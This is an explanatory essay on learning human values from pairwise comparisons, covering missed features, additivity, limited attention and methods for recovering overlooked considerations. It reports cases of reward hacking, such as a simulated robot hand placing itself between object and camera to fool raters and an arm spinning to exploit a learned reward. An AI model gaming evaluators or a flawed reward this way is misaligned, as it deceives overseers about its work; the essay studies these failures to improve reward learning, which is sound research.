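Now suppose comfort counts only when control is at least 5, perhaps because people can't enjoy a comfortable home if somebody else can take it away. Gamble 1 is then worth an average of 14 and gamble 2 only 11, so a person with these values should prefer gamble 1. But someone who fears getting the worst of everything might choose gamble 2 even if the features don't affect each other's value. The test can therefore show that adding up the features' values is wrong for gambles without showing why.

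The same rule can make the learner overvalue world A in the three-world example. Worlds B and C are still worth 27 and 26, because control is at least 5 in both. If people judge only worlds like these, the learner will correctly infer that comfort and health count once and control counts double. Applied to world A, with comfort 8, health 8 and control 2, these weights give 8 + 8 + 4 = 20. The true value is 12, because A's comfort counts for nothing.

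A still comes last, so this error is harmless. But a world D with comfort 10, health 10 and control 4 would score 28 under the learned weights, which ranks it above B, although its true value is 18. A system searching for the highest score would choose D. Asking a million more questions about worlds like B and C wouldn't help, because the weights are already correct for all of them.

### The additive fallacy

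Moral philosophers have argued over a similar inference. James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One does so, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thought they behave equally badly, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Kagan (1988) objects to this kind of argument in *The additive fallacy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thinks it assumes that a factor that matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise the same. That would be true if each factor contributed separately to a total, but factors can also change each other's importance. The difference between killing and letting die might therefore matter in some cases but not in the one with the cousins.

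A learner that applies its weights for comfort to world A makes the same assumption in the opposite direction. Comfort makes a difference in one group of worlds, and the learner treats it as making the same difference in every world.

Defenders of additivity reply that the problem comes from choosing the wrong parts. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz says that he likes cycling and likes listening to music but doesn't like doing both together. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing. Once focus is counted as a separate part, the values add up again. The same repair works for world A if we replace "comfort" with "comfort that people have the power to keep", which equals comfort when control is at least 5 and zero otherwise. A then scores 0 + 8 + 4 = 12, as it should.

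Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, goes further and argues that additivity places almost no limits on how good whole worlds can be when the parts are propositions about a world. His example is a view associated with Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Brown shows that a sum can express this view without giving happiness both a positive and a negative value. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" both rule out the possibility that she is neither, so adding their values counts that part twice. The value of "she is virtuous and happy" should instead be the value of "she is virtuous" plus the value of "if she is virtuous, she is happy". For a vicious person, the second part is "if she is vicious, she is happy", which is a different proposition and can have a different value.

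Schwarz and Brown are right that someone can nearly always find parts whose values add up. Schwarz even allows treating the whole world as a single feature if nothing else works. But a learner uses sums because a few weights then determine the values of a huge number of worlds. Thirty yes-or-no features need only thirty weights. Including every pair of features adds 435 more, and every group of three adds another 4,060. If every combination can have its own value, the learner knows nothing about a world's value until somebody judges that world. The defence of additivity therefore doesn't show whether the features the learner already has are the right ones.

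People's answers can provide some evidence about whether their values are additive. Suppose two worlds have the same health and control, but one has comfort 8 and the other comfort 2. If control is 7 in both, people should choose the more comfortable world 77% of the time. If control is 2 in both, they should still choose it 77% of the time if their values are additive, but 50% of the time if comfort counts only when control is at least 5. About 30 answers to the question with control at 2 are usually enough to tell these predictions apart.

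Testing every pair of thirty features this way would take about 13,000 answers, even with only one question per pair, and could still miss effects that involve three features or appear only at extreme levels. That is manageable if hundreds of people share the work, but a designer can do better by starting with the worlds that currently score highest. For world D, the designer would ask whether people still want its comfort when they have so little control, before relying on a weight on comfort learned from worlds where they had more control.

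## How an unnoticed feature reverses a ranking

Missing a feature doesn't always change which world an evaluator prefers. In the three-world example, A leads B by 3 points on comfort and health. But B has 5 more points of control, which count double, so A loses 10 points on the feature that the evaluator misses:

true lead = lead on noticed features + lead on missed features

−7 = 3 − 10

The ranking reverses because the difference the evaluator missed favours B and is larger than the noticed difference favouring A. If B's control were 3 instead of 7, A would trail B by only 2 points on control and would be better overall by 1. An evaluator who overlooked control would then exaggerate A's lead but still pick the right world. So overlooking a minor feature can reverse a close comparison, while the ranking stays the same if the overlooked feature is very important but the two worlds hardly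 differ on it.

### Four ways to miss a feature

The simplest way for a feature to go unnoticed is for the description to leave it out. A page about World A might cover its homes and hospitals without mentioning who runs the country. OpenAI reported an example in 2017 from its work training robots with people's comparisons of video clips. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it. People rewarded this because the clips didn't show how far the hand was from the object.

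An evaluator can also overlook a feature that the description includes. Suppose the second page on World A mentions that the council appoints its own successors, but the evaluator has already read forty pairs of worlds that afternoon and skims past the sentence.

Another evaluator might read the sentence carefully but miss what it implies. They may picture something like the board of a well-run charity and not realise that nobody could remove the council if it started to treat people badly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give a real example in *Facts vs. Fears*, a paper on how people judge risks. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also give people a false sense of security that encourages building on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. Someone comparing a valley that has a dam with one that doesn't could know about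 the dam and still wrongly expect smaller losses in the valley that has it.

The hardest feature to notice is one the evaluator has no concept of. Suppose World A holds elections, but a company's software works out which wording will persuade each voter and writes their news accordingly. An evaluator from 1850 might ask about bribery, censorship and stuffed ballot boxes, and get a reassuring answer every time. Experts can be in a similar position. According to Slovic and colleagues, the pesticide DDT came into widespread use before scientists had considered that it might have the side effects that later changed its reputation.

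These failures need different remedies. Adding a sentence about the council fixes an omission, but it doesn't help an evaluator who would skim past it or misunderstand it. If neither the writer nor the evaluator has the concept, nobody knows which sentence to add. The learner can't tell from a single answer which failure occurred, because the evaluator picks A in all four cases.

### What people assume about the rest

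Nobody can imagine a country with no particular way of making decisions, so if a description doesn't mention one, evaluators have to assume one. The ranking can depend on which one they assume. The table gives the apparent values of the three worlds under three assumptions about control.

| World | Control is 5 everywhere | Control equals comfort | Control is 10 minus comfort | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
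| A | 26 | 32 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 23 | 25 | 21 | 27 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 26 |

If evaluators assume that control is the same everywhere, A leads B by 3 points, as it does when they ignore control. Telling them to assume that anything unmentioned is the same as today leads to the same result, because it makes their assumptions uniform without making them true. If evaluators assume that comfortable worlds are also free, A's lead grows to 7 points. B's true lead over A is also 7 points, so 80% of these evaluators would choose A, whereas 80% of informed evaluators would choose B. Evaluators who assume that people usually give up control in exchange for comfort would rank B first, but by only 1 point.

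People often don't allow enough for what a description leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using diagrams of why a car might fail to start. In Slovic and colleagues' account, 93 students saw a diagram with six named causes, such as the battery and the ignition, and a branch for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another 29 students saw a diagram that omitted the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

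Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39.0 failures to the three causes left out of the shorter diagram, and 7.8 to other problems. The group with the shorter diagram should therefore have put 46.8 failures under other problems, but they put only 14.0 there. They attributed most of the difference to the causes they could see, especially the battery and the fuel. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

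Professional mechanics did somewhat better. With the same three causes missing, they put 21.5 failures under other problems when the right figure was 44.1. They made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16% for the students, although only 29 mechanics took part. Slovic and colleagues' description of them as almost as insensitive to omissions as ordinary people therefore seems a little harsh. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully. Expert evaluators would probably help with comparing worlds, but they wouldn't remove the problem.

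The students may have been reasoning sensibly, since a reader might assume that a list of causes includes the common ones. An evaluator could likewise think that the description would have mentioned an unelected government if World A had one. That inference is good only if the writer was honest and careful enough to think of the question. The students were also judging how likely things were, not how good they were. Even so, an empty line for "other considerations" isn't enough to make people give those considerations their proper weight.

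People can also give too much weight to features they notice. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in California and two in the Midwest. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student at another university who shared their values and interests.

| | California's lead in overall satisfaction |
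|---|---|
| Students' ratings of their own lives | 0.01 |
| Predictions by Midwesterners | 0.57 |
| Predictions by Californians | 0.64 |

Californians really were more satisfied with their climate, by 2.35 points. But this made no difference to their satisfaction with life as a whole, perhaps because people don't think much about the weather when they consider how their lives are going. Schkade and Kahneman call the mistake in the predictions a *focusing illusion*. When people judge a whole while thinking about one part, they give that part too much weight. The predictions fit this explanation, because California's predicted lead was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for predicted satisfaction with the winter weather.

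The students also imagined advantages that weren't there. Californians expected students in California to be 0.98 points more satisfied with their job prospects, but the actual ratings were about the same in both regions. Schkade and Kahneman suggest that this may be a *halo effect*, in which one good feature makes others look better. An evaluator who assumes that a comfortable world must also be free would make the same mistake. However, both groups expected students in the Midwest to be more satisfied with their personal safety, when students in California actually were. Stereotypes about the two regions probably explain this better than a halo effect does.

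In a smaller survey in the same paper, people's judgement reversed depending on whether they knew a paraplegic. Among 119 students, those who had never known one thought that paraplegics were in a bad mood more often than a good one (43% against 32%). Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought the opposite (20% against 53%). The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the likely reason is that the first knew only one fact about a paraplegic's life and imagined the rest from it.

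These studies measured satisfaction and mood, and people may care about more than that when they compare worlds. Someone could reasonably prefer a sunnier world that made nobody more satisfied. Still, the focusing illusion is a drawback of showing worlds in pairs. Pairing makes unfamiliar figures easier to judge, but it also draws attention to whichever differences the description mentions.

### How a missed feature can look like indifference

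A description will probably lead only some evaluators to notice control, so the vote between A and B depends on how many do.

| Share of evaluators who notice control | Share who choose A over B |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| One third | 50% |
| Two thirds | 35% |
| All | 20% |

When a third of evaluators notice the control, the vote is even. A learner that uses the Bradley–Terry model will then score the two worlds equally, although B is 7 points better. If the evaluators who don't notice the control also assume that comfortable worlds are free, half have to notice it before the vote is even.

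A single evaluator can produce the same result by noticing control but giving it too little weight. World A leads by 3 points on comfort and health and trails by 10 on control, so someone who gives control only 30% of its proper weight will find the two worlds equally good.

Comparisons with C don't correct the error. When a third of evaluators notice control, about 59% choose A over C and 61% choose B over C. The learner will rank A and B almost level and C clearly last, even though C is only 1 point behind B and is 6 points ahead of A. Asking 10,000 more people would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't change the ranking.

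### A model of limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a general account of how this happens. It uses the *log odds* of a choice, the natural logarithm of the chance of picking one option divided by the chance of picking the other. An even split has log odds of 0, a 65% majority about 0.6 and an 80% majority about 1.4. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds are simply proportional to the difference in value. Xing's model adds two things:

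log odds = default + attention × difference in value

The difference in value is the difference an evaluator would find after taking in all the relevant information. *Attention* is a number, zero or higher, that measures how much this difference affects the answer, and it can vary from pair to pair. The *default* is anything that pushes people towards one option regardless of its value, such as its position on the page or what they expected beforehand.

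The model draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine a choice only as far as the effort seems worthwhile. In Xing's version, a person maximises their expected payoff minus a penalty for each unit of information they take in, and their attention equals 1 divided by that penalty. If the penalty for learning about a world's institutions doubles, the difference between the worlds counts half as much. This derivation is exact only under special conditions, so Xing treats the equation as a simplified description of behaviour. Xing also found patterns in two existing datasets that fit the model, though they could have other explanations.

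In the model, a vote can be nearly even because the options are close in value or because a large difference between them is hard to see. B is truly ahead by 7 points, and at full attention, which is 0.2 in the report's formula, 20% of people choose A. When attention falls to 0.02, 47% do. A standard learner treats a nearly even vote as a sign of a small difference in value, whichever the cause.

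Low attention also makes each answer much less informative. Suppose a learner must pick the better of two worlds with at most a 5% chance of error, given that they differ by 7 points and given people's level of attention. By Xing's formula, the learner needs at least 2 answers if attention is 0.2 and at least 166 if it is 0.02. If attention is zero, no number of answers is enough.

On its own, however, low attention only brings a vote closer to even and never produces a majority for the worse world. To get 65% for A, the model needs a default. Evaluators who miss control fail to subtract the 10 points that A loses on it, which works like a default of 0.2 × 10 = 2 in A's favour:

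2 + 0.2 × (−7) = 0.6

Xing shows that when a default amounts to a fixed bonus for each option, such as extra credit for a familiar format, Bradley–Terry scores can fit the answers perfectly, and the learner will count the bonus as value. This happens in the three-world example, where each world's bonus comes from the control that evaluators failed to count, and nothing in the answers reveals the error.

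### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

Scores can put the wrong option first even when there are no defaults and most people choose correctly in every pair. Xing proves this with three options, here called K, L and M, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose K's advantage is in its institutions, which are hard to judge, while L is better than M in something obvious like housing. With one set of numbers that fits Xing's example, the choices are:

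| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Share who choose the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and L | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| K and M | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| L and M | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If 100 people judge each pair, K wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons and L wins 40 + 88 = 128. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by total wins here, so it puts L first. K is the best option and beats both others, but its advantages are harder to see than L's advantage over M, so it wins by smaller margins.

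If people paid equal attention to all three pairs, the scores would be stretched or squeezed but would stay in the right order. A learner that used only the winner of each pair would have chosen K. The log odds also don't add up, which is a warning sign. K leads L by 0.4 and L leads M by 2, so K should lead M by 2.4, but its lead is only 0.4. Splitting off the cyclic part of the answers, as in the previous section, would reveal the inconsistency.

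None of these safeguards would catch the mistake about World A. When evaluators overlook control, most choose A over both B and C, so those majorities are wrong. The leads also add up exactly, so there is no cyclic part to find.

### Why choices do not reveal what people missed

It might seem that a better statistical method could separate value from attention and defaults. Xing proves that choices alone are not enough to do this. Take any values for the worlds and any amount of attention for each pair, and then set each pair's default to

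default = observed log odds − attention × difference in value

Putting this default back into the model gives exactly the observed log odds. The same can be done for every pair at once, so any ranking of the worlds fits the answers, including the true ranking and its opposite. In other words, value, attention and default are *not identified*, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can determine them. Here are four explanations of why 65% of people chose A over B:

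| Explanation | A's lead in value | Attention | Default | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and people can tell | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A is far better, but people barely notice | 30 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A is worse, but people miss its main fault | −7 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| The answers have nothing to do with value | anything | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Collecting more answers would only give a more accurate estimate of the 0.6. A larger neural network would have the same problem. So would a learner that starts with beliefs about which values are likely, because its choice between the explanations would depend on those beliefs and not on the answers.

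This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but attention can't be negative in Xing's model, which rules out their example of someone who gets everything backwards. The model still can't be used to tell whether someone prefers A or missed something about it.

One objection is that this result is too easy to get, because a model with a separate default for every pair can fit anything. Xing also considers a model without defaults, in which the majority must be right about every pair and the answers leave open only how large the differences are. This is a big improvement if there really are no defaults. That assumption is false in the three-world example, and a learner that relied on it would be certain that A is the best world.

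The proof covers choices between fixed descriptions. A designer may be able to learn more by changing what people see, or by recording something besides which world they chose.

### When the learner misses the feature

Evaluators can notice everything that matters and the learner can still get their values wrong. Suppose everyone reads about the council and judges the three worlds correctly, but the learner's records contain only the comfort and health scores. It sees that 80% of people choose B over A, although A is both more comfortable and healthier. Two weights explain all three comparisons exactly:

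value = −5 × comfort + 3 × health

These weights put B 7 points ahead of A and 1 point ahead of C, as in the true ranking. But they also imply that people dislike comfort. A system that used them would rank a world with comfort 0 and health 10 above all three, even if nobody there had any control. The learner has used low comfort as a substitute for high control, because the two happened to go together in the worlds it learned from.

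*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure in a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. A program that knew the true reward compared pairs of the robot's attempts, so the failure could not have come from a human evaluator missing something. The robot then trained on a reward learned from these comparisons.

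| What the robot trained on | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Learned reward, with all the relevant features | 97% |
| Learned reward, without information about the food | 4% |
| True reward, with the robot unable to observe the food | 99% |

Without information about the food, the learned reward gave too much weight to the spoon's position and to irrelevant features, such as the angle of one robot joint. The robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. The last row shows that a robot could do the task without observing the food, so the missing information caused the failure by distorting the learned reward.

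Testing how well a learned reward predicts new comparisons, the usual check, can miss this kind of error. In another task, Tien and colleagues used a learned reward to train a robot arm to reach a target, giving the reward learner all the information it needed plus some irrelevant features. The learned reward predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly, but the arm succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% when it trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin very fast, because faster movement was correlated with slightly better results in the training examples. None of those examples showed an arm spinning that fast, so the test comparisons did not reveal the problem.

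## Finding the features people missed

Since choices alone can't show what evaluators missed, a designer can question evaluators, look for patterns in the answers that no set of scores could produce, or change a description and see whether anyone notices. None of these methods catches all four failures: omission, oversight, misunderstanding and the lack of a concept.

### Asking people what matters to them

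The simplest method is to ask evaluators what they care about, but their first answers will leave out a lot. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, had MBA students write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these they had already written down. The researchers repeated this with executive MBA students and with students looking for a summer internship. The table gives averages per person.

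| Decision | People | Objectives that mattered | Listed unprompted | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people failed to list about half of their own objectives. The internship students did no better, although they had a week to think and got a reminder halfway through. Many of the missing objectives were important. In the first study, 71% of students overlooked at least one of their own top five. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had listed, and 35% had missed the one they ranked most important.

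Ratings from the internship study suggest that students weren't just ticking extra objectives to look thorough. The researchers added an objective that nobody had listed, mentoring other employees, to the final rating sheet. Students rated it only 2.9 out of 9, compared with 6.8 for objectives they had recognised on the master list and 7.4 for those they had listed themselves. The master list may still have given people new wishes instead of reminding them of old ones, which is harder to rule out. Bond and colleagues also have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions.

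Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people list more of their objectives. In one experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then had a second chance to add more. Some only reviewed their lists, while the others first read a warning that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives and that the missing ones matter just as much.

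| Instruction | Average number of objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.6 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.8 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.6 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.1 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.9 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.9 |

The students rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones. In another experiment, giving examples did not help. Students who began with four sample objectives later recognised 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who began with a blank page. The examples may have kept students' attention on similar objectives. Evaluators should therefore write their own lists, read the warning and try again before seeing anyone else's.

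Nobody has a master list for whole worlds, but a designer can build one by combining many people's lists. The 2008 paper describes how Keeney did this for Seagate Software. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with topics such as customers and society, and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 objectives, but each executive named only 14 on average, and only one named more than half. Only one executive mentioned being a good corporate citizen. The executives agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted, although this is weaker evidence than the students' individual ticks because the executives responded as a group to a finished chart.

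A language model could also draft a list. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, found that most AI-written objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets often left out important considerations and included inessential or overlapping ones. In the INFORMS press release *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, Keeney called two such lists better than most individuals could create, but said neither was fit for a good decision analysis, which should count only the things people want for their own sake. For example, if someone wants elections only because they lead to fair treatment, counting both would count fair treatment twice. Extra entries do little harm when the list is only meant to jog people's memories, so an AI-written list is a useful supplement to lists from people.

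Comparing the final list with the descriptions can reveal features that the descriptions omit. It can't show what people noticed in a particular pair, since someone may list fair elections and still skim past the sentence about World A's council.

### Asking what decided an answer

A designer can ask evaluators to explain each choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tried this with simulated driving. People watched two ways for a car to behave in the same traffic and chose the one they preferred. They then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, was most responsible for their choice. The learner assumed that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in value:

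P(evaluator names feature f) is proportional to e^(k × weight of f × size of the difference in f)

The parameter k sets how reliably people name the right feature. In the three-world example, A and B differ by 2 points for comfort, 1 for health and 10 for control. With k at 0.2, an informed evaluator would name control 73% of the time. For someone who hadn't noticed control, its contribution would be zero, but the formula would still give a 27% chance of naming it, because it allows for mistakes. If few people name control, that suggests most of them either missed it or don't care about it.

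Ten students answered 20 questions with feature queries and 20 without. They then watched cars that followed the two learned reward functions in ten new situations, and 74% of the time they preferred the car whose reward function was learned with feature queries. In a pilot study, people also made fewer mistakes in the comparisons when they had to name a feature. This could be because the system chose pairs that differed in only a few features, making them easier to compare.

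The study was small, and its learner already had a list of the relevant features. A question with seven options can't reveal an eighth feature, so a designer should add a blank where people can name another one. Basu and colleagues also found in simulations that the learner did better when people could say they didn't know which feature mattered most.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let people teach a robot a feature it lacked. Suppose the robot doesn't know that it should keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The person gives it a *feature trace* by moving the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to a safe distance. The robot learns that the feature gets weaker at every step, so a trace with ten positions provides 45 ordered pairs without anyone assigning numbers. Once the robot has learned the feature, it can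 work out how much weight to give it.

Non-experts taught useful features to a simulated robot arm, though the benefits were less clear when they taught every feature from scratch. An evaluator could teach a feature of worlds, such as control, by ranking ten descriptions from most to least control. This would help when people know about a feature that the learner has no record of.

In one version, the robot asks for traces when it detects that its features are incomplete. This wouldn't always work for comparisons of worlds. The learner that used low comfort as a substitute for high control fitted every comparison exactly, so it would not have detected that a feature was missing or asked for traces.

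Both of these methods come from robotics. In more recent work with language models, some of the annotators who compared responses for the Community Alignment dataset also explained their choices in their own words. Explanations like these remove the need for a fixed list of features. But people often struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately, so it helps to check their explanations against their choices.

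### Extracting features from existing answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find the features that predict people's choices without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method works on data in which people chose between two pieces of text, usually responses from a language model:

1. Turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
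2. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active in any pair.
3. Have a language model describe each feature from five pairs in which it is strong, then check the description on 300 other pairs.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

On average across seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. The method had not used the explanations in Community Alignment, but about 60% of them matched at least one feature active in the pair they explained, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

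The first three steps don't use people's choices, so a designer can run them before collecting any. They show which features vary between the options. If both worlds in every pair have the same kind of government, people's answers can't reveal a preference about government. Movva and colleagues compared Community Alignment with another dataset, PRISM, whose annotators had the same instructions. PRISM's responses differed mostly in style and in whether the model would answer, while Community Alignment's differed more in content and values. This is probably because PRISM's responses were sampled from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model that was asked for responses with diverse values.

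The last step shows what influenced people, which isn't always what they value. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability reduced a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to those questions. A learner could easily conclude that people dislike sustainability and apply this to worlds where it matters a great deal.

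On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on responses from language models, refusing a request reduced a response's chance of winning by 31 points. Many of these refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 such comparisons before training a reward model, which raised its accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) with no loss on other tests. Finding a feature can therefore make it possible to fix a learned reward. But they replaced the voters' judgement with their own, and nobody checked whether the voters would have agreed on reflection.

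The method finds only features that affected people's answers, which is its main weakness for finding features they missed. It is more useful when a designer compares its results with the lists of what people said they cared about. If many people list control but it doesn't affect their choices, they may have missed it in the worlds they compared. If bullet points in the descriptions affect their choices but appear on nobody's list, the learner may be treating a preference about presentation as a preference about worlds.

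### Looking for traces in the data

Some errors can show up in people's answers even when the designer has no particular feature in mind. If some differences are harder to notice than others, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C may not equal A's lead over C. Xing looked for this mismatch in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, after dropping ties and keeping only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes.

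The cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds. Chance would produce some cycles even if scores could explain everything, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

This is good evidence that no single set of scores explains the votes, but weaker evidence that limited attention is the reason. The data combine votes from many people on many different questions, which can create cycles even if no one's attention is limited. The website also chose which models to pair. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the result became weaker (p = 0.06). No individual cycle stood out, so a designer couldn't use the test to learn which feature to look for. The test also wouldn't detect the mistake about World A, which produces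 no cycle.

Response times are another possible source of evidence. Xing analysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference for each choice. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

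A person's choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still very little per answer but more than the choice provided. People's sensitivity to the difference varied sixfold, so the same difference could be obvious to one person and hard for another to see.

Xing points out that this task tested perception instead of preferences, and that response times depend on the difficulty of the question. When people compare worlds, response times would also depend on the length of the descriptions and on reading speed. Most importantly, a slow answer can show that someone is struggling with a difference, but not that they have missed one. An evaluator who never notices control may choose World A quickly and confidently.

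The experiment also tracked people's eyes. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, though people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it. For written descriptions, eye tracking could show that an evaluator skipped the sentence about the council, but not whether someone who read it understood it.

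### Looking for hidden groups

If half of the evaluators choose A over B, they may all be unsure, or they may belong to groups that see the choice differently. For example, a third of them may notice control and choose A 20% of the time, while the rest choose it 65% of the time. A designer can find out which is the case by asking each person several similar questions.

Suppose each person answers ten questions like this, each between a more comfortable world and a freer one. If everyone had a 50% chance of choosing comfort each time, about 5% of people would choose it at most twice. With the two groups, about 23% would. The overall vote is the same in both cases, but you can tell from the wider spread in individual answers that something divides people.

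Standard training doesn't explicitly model disagreements (Siththaranjan et al., 2024, cited in Movva et al.). Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data. They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. If the range is wide, the answers may depend on something hidden.

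Movva and colleagues looked for differences between annotators in Community Alignment by estimating how strongly each feature affected each annotator's choices. The largest disagreement was about formatting. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Taking each annotator's formatting preference into account slightly improved predictions for new conversations.

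When evaluators disagree about worlds, their disagreement doesn't show whether they have different values or noticed different things. Telling everyone about control can help distinguish these causes, provided the designer uses the earlier tests for undue pressure. But if every evaluator misses the same feature, there will be no disagreement to find.

### Planting a feature

A designer can also measure how often people miss things by putting a known feature into a description. Suppose two descriptions are identical, except that one says halfway down the second page that the government may read private letters. One group of evaluators sees this sentence in bold at the top, and 88% of them choose the other world. A second group sees it in its normal place, and 60% choose the other world. If people who miss the sentence choose at random, about 26% of the second group noticed it:

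0.26 × 88% + 0.74 × 50% ≈ 60%

These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that people give the sentence proper weight when it is in bold. The bolding may make them give it too much. If only 80% would choose the other world after considering everything properly, the same result would mean that a third noticed the sentence.

The designer can also ask people afterwards what differed between the worlds. Someone who remembers the sentence but still chooses at random may not care about it or may have misunderstood what it allows. Some people will claim to remember things that weren't there, so a list of possible differences should include a few false ones. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If 10 out of 40 people mention the sentence, the true share who would mention it could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

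Features planted in a world's description are best for testing when people overlook things. If people miss more on the second page than on the first, or more after an hour of reading, a designer can use that to decide how long descriptions and sessions should be. But a result from planting surveillance may not apply to a subtler feature, such as how a council chooses its successors, and designers can't plant a feature they have no concept of.

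### When to stop looking

A designer needs some idea of how many features remain undiscovered. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. In a method called *capture–recapture*, they mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain after two reviewers inspect the same program. Applying it to features of worlds is only an illustration, not an established practice.

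Suppose two independent teams look for features that matter in a set of worlds. One team lists 12 and the other lists 10, with 8 on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12 features, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the features, its 10 features imply a total of 15:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

That suggests only one is missing. But the calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that no features are much harder to find than others. Features that everyone tends to miss break the second assumption. In this invented example, 14 features are easy to find and 10 are hard:

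| Type of feature | Number | Chance that a team finds each one | Average found per team | Average found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 80% | 11.2 | 8.96 |
| Hard | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| All | 24 | | 11.7 | 8.99 |

The estimate would be 11.7 × 11.7 / 8.99, or about 15, although there are 24 features. The teams' lists overlap a lot because both teams found the easy features, and this makes the search look almost complete. The underestimate would be worse if the teams had the same training. But if one team were economists and the other doctors, their lists might overlap so little that the estimate would be too high.

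The estimate also depends on which entries are judged to mean the same thing. If "freedom" on one list and "control over institutions" on the other are not counted as a match, and one other pair is also rejected, the overlap falls from 8 to 6 and the estimate rises from 15 to 20. This problem arises in practice. One student in the studies of objectives matched "provides an enjoyable environment" with an entry about networking contacts.

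With more than two lists, a designer can use a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which doesn't assume that all features are equally easy to find. It gives a rough minimum for the number still missing:

(number on exactly one list)² / (2 × number on exactly two lists)

Of Seagate's 39 objectives, 3 came from exactly one executive and 7 from exactly two, so the estimated minimum number of missed objectives is 3² / (2 × 7), or about 0.6. This low estimate is only weak reassurance, because all 12 people were executives of the same company and the same person interviewed them. A customer or someone living next to one of the factories might have named several objectives that none of the executives would have.

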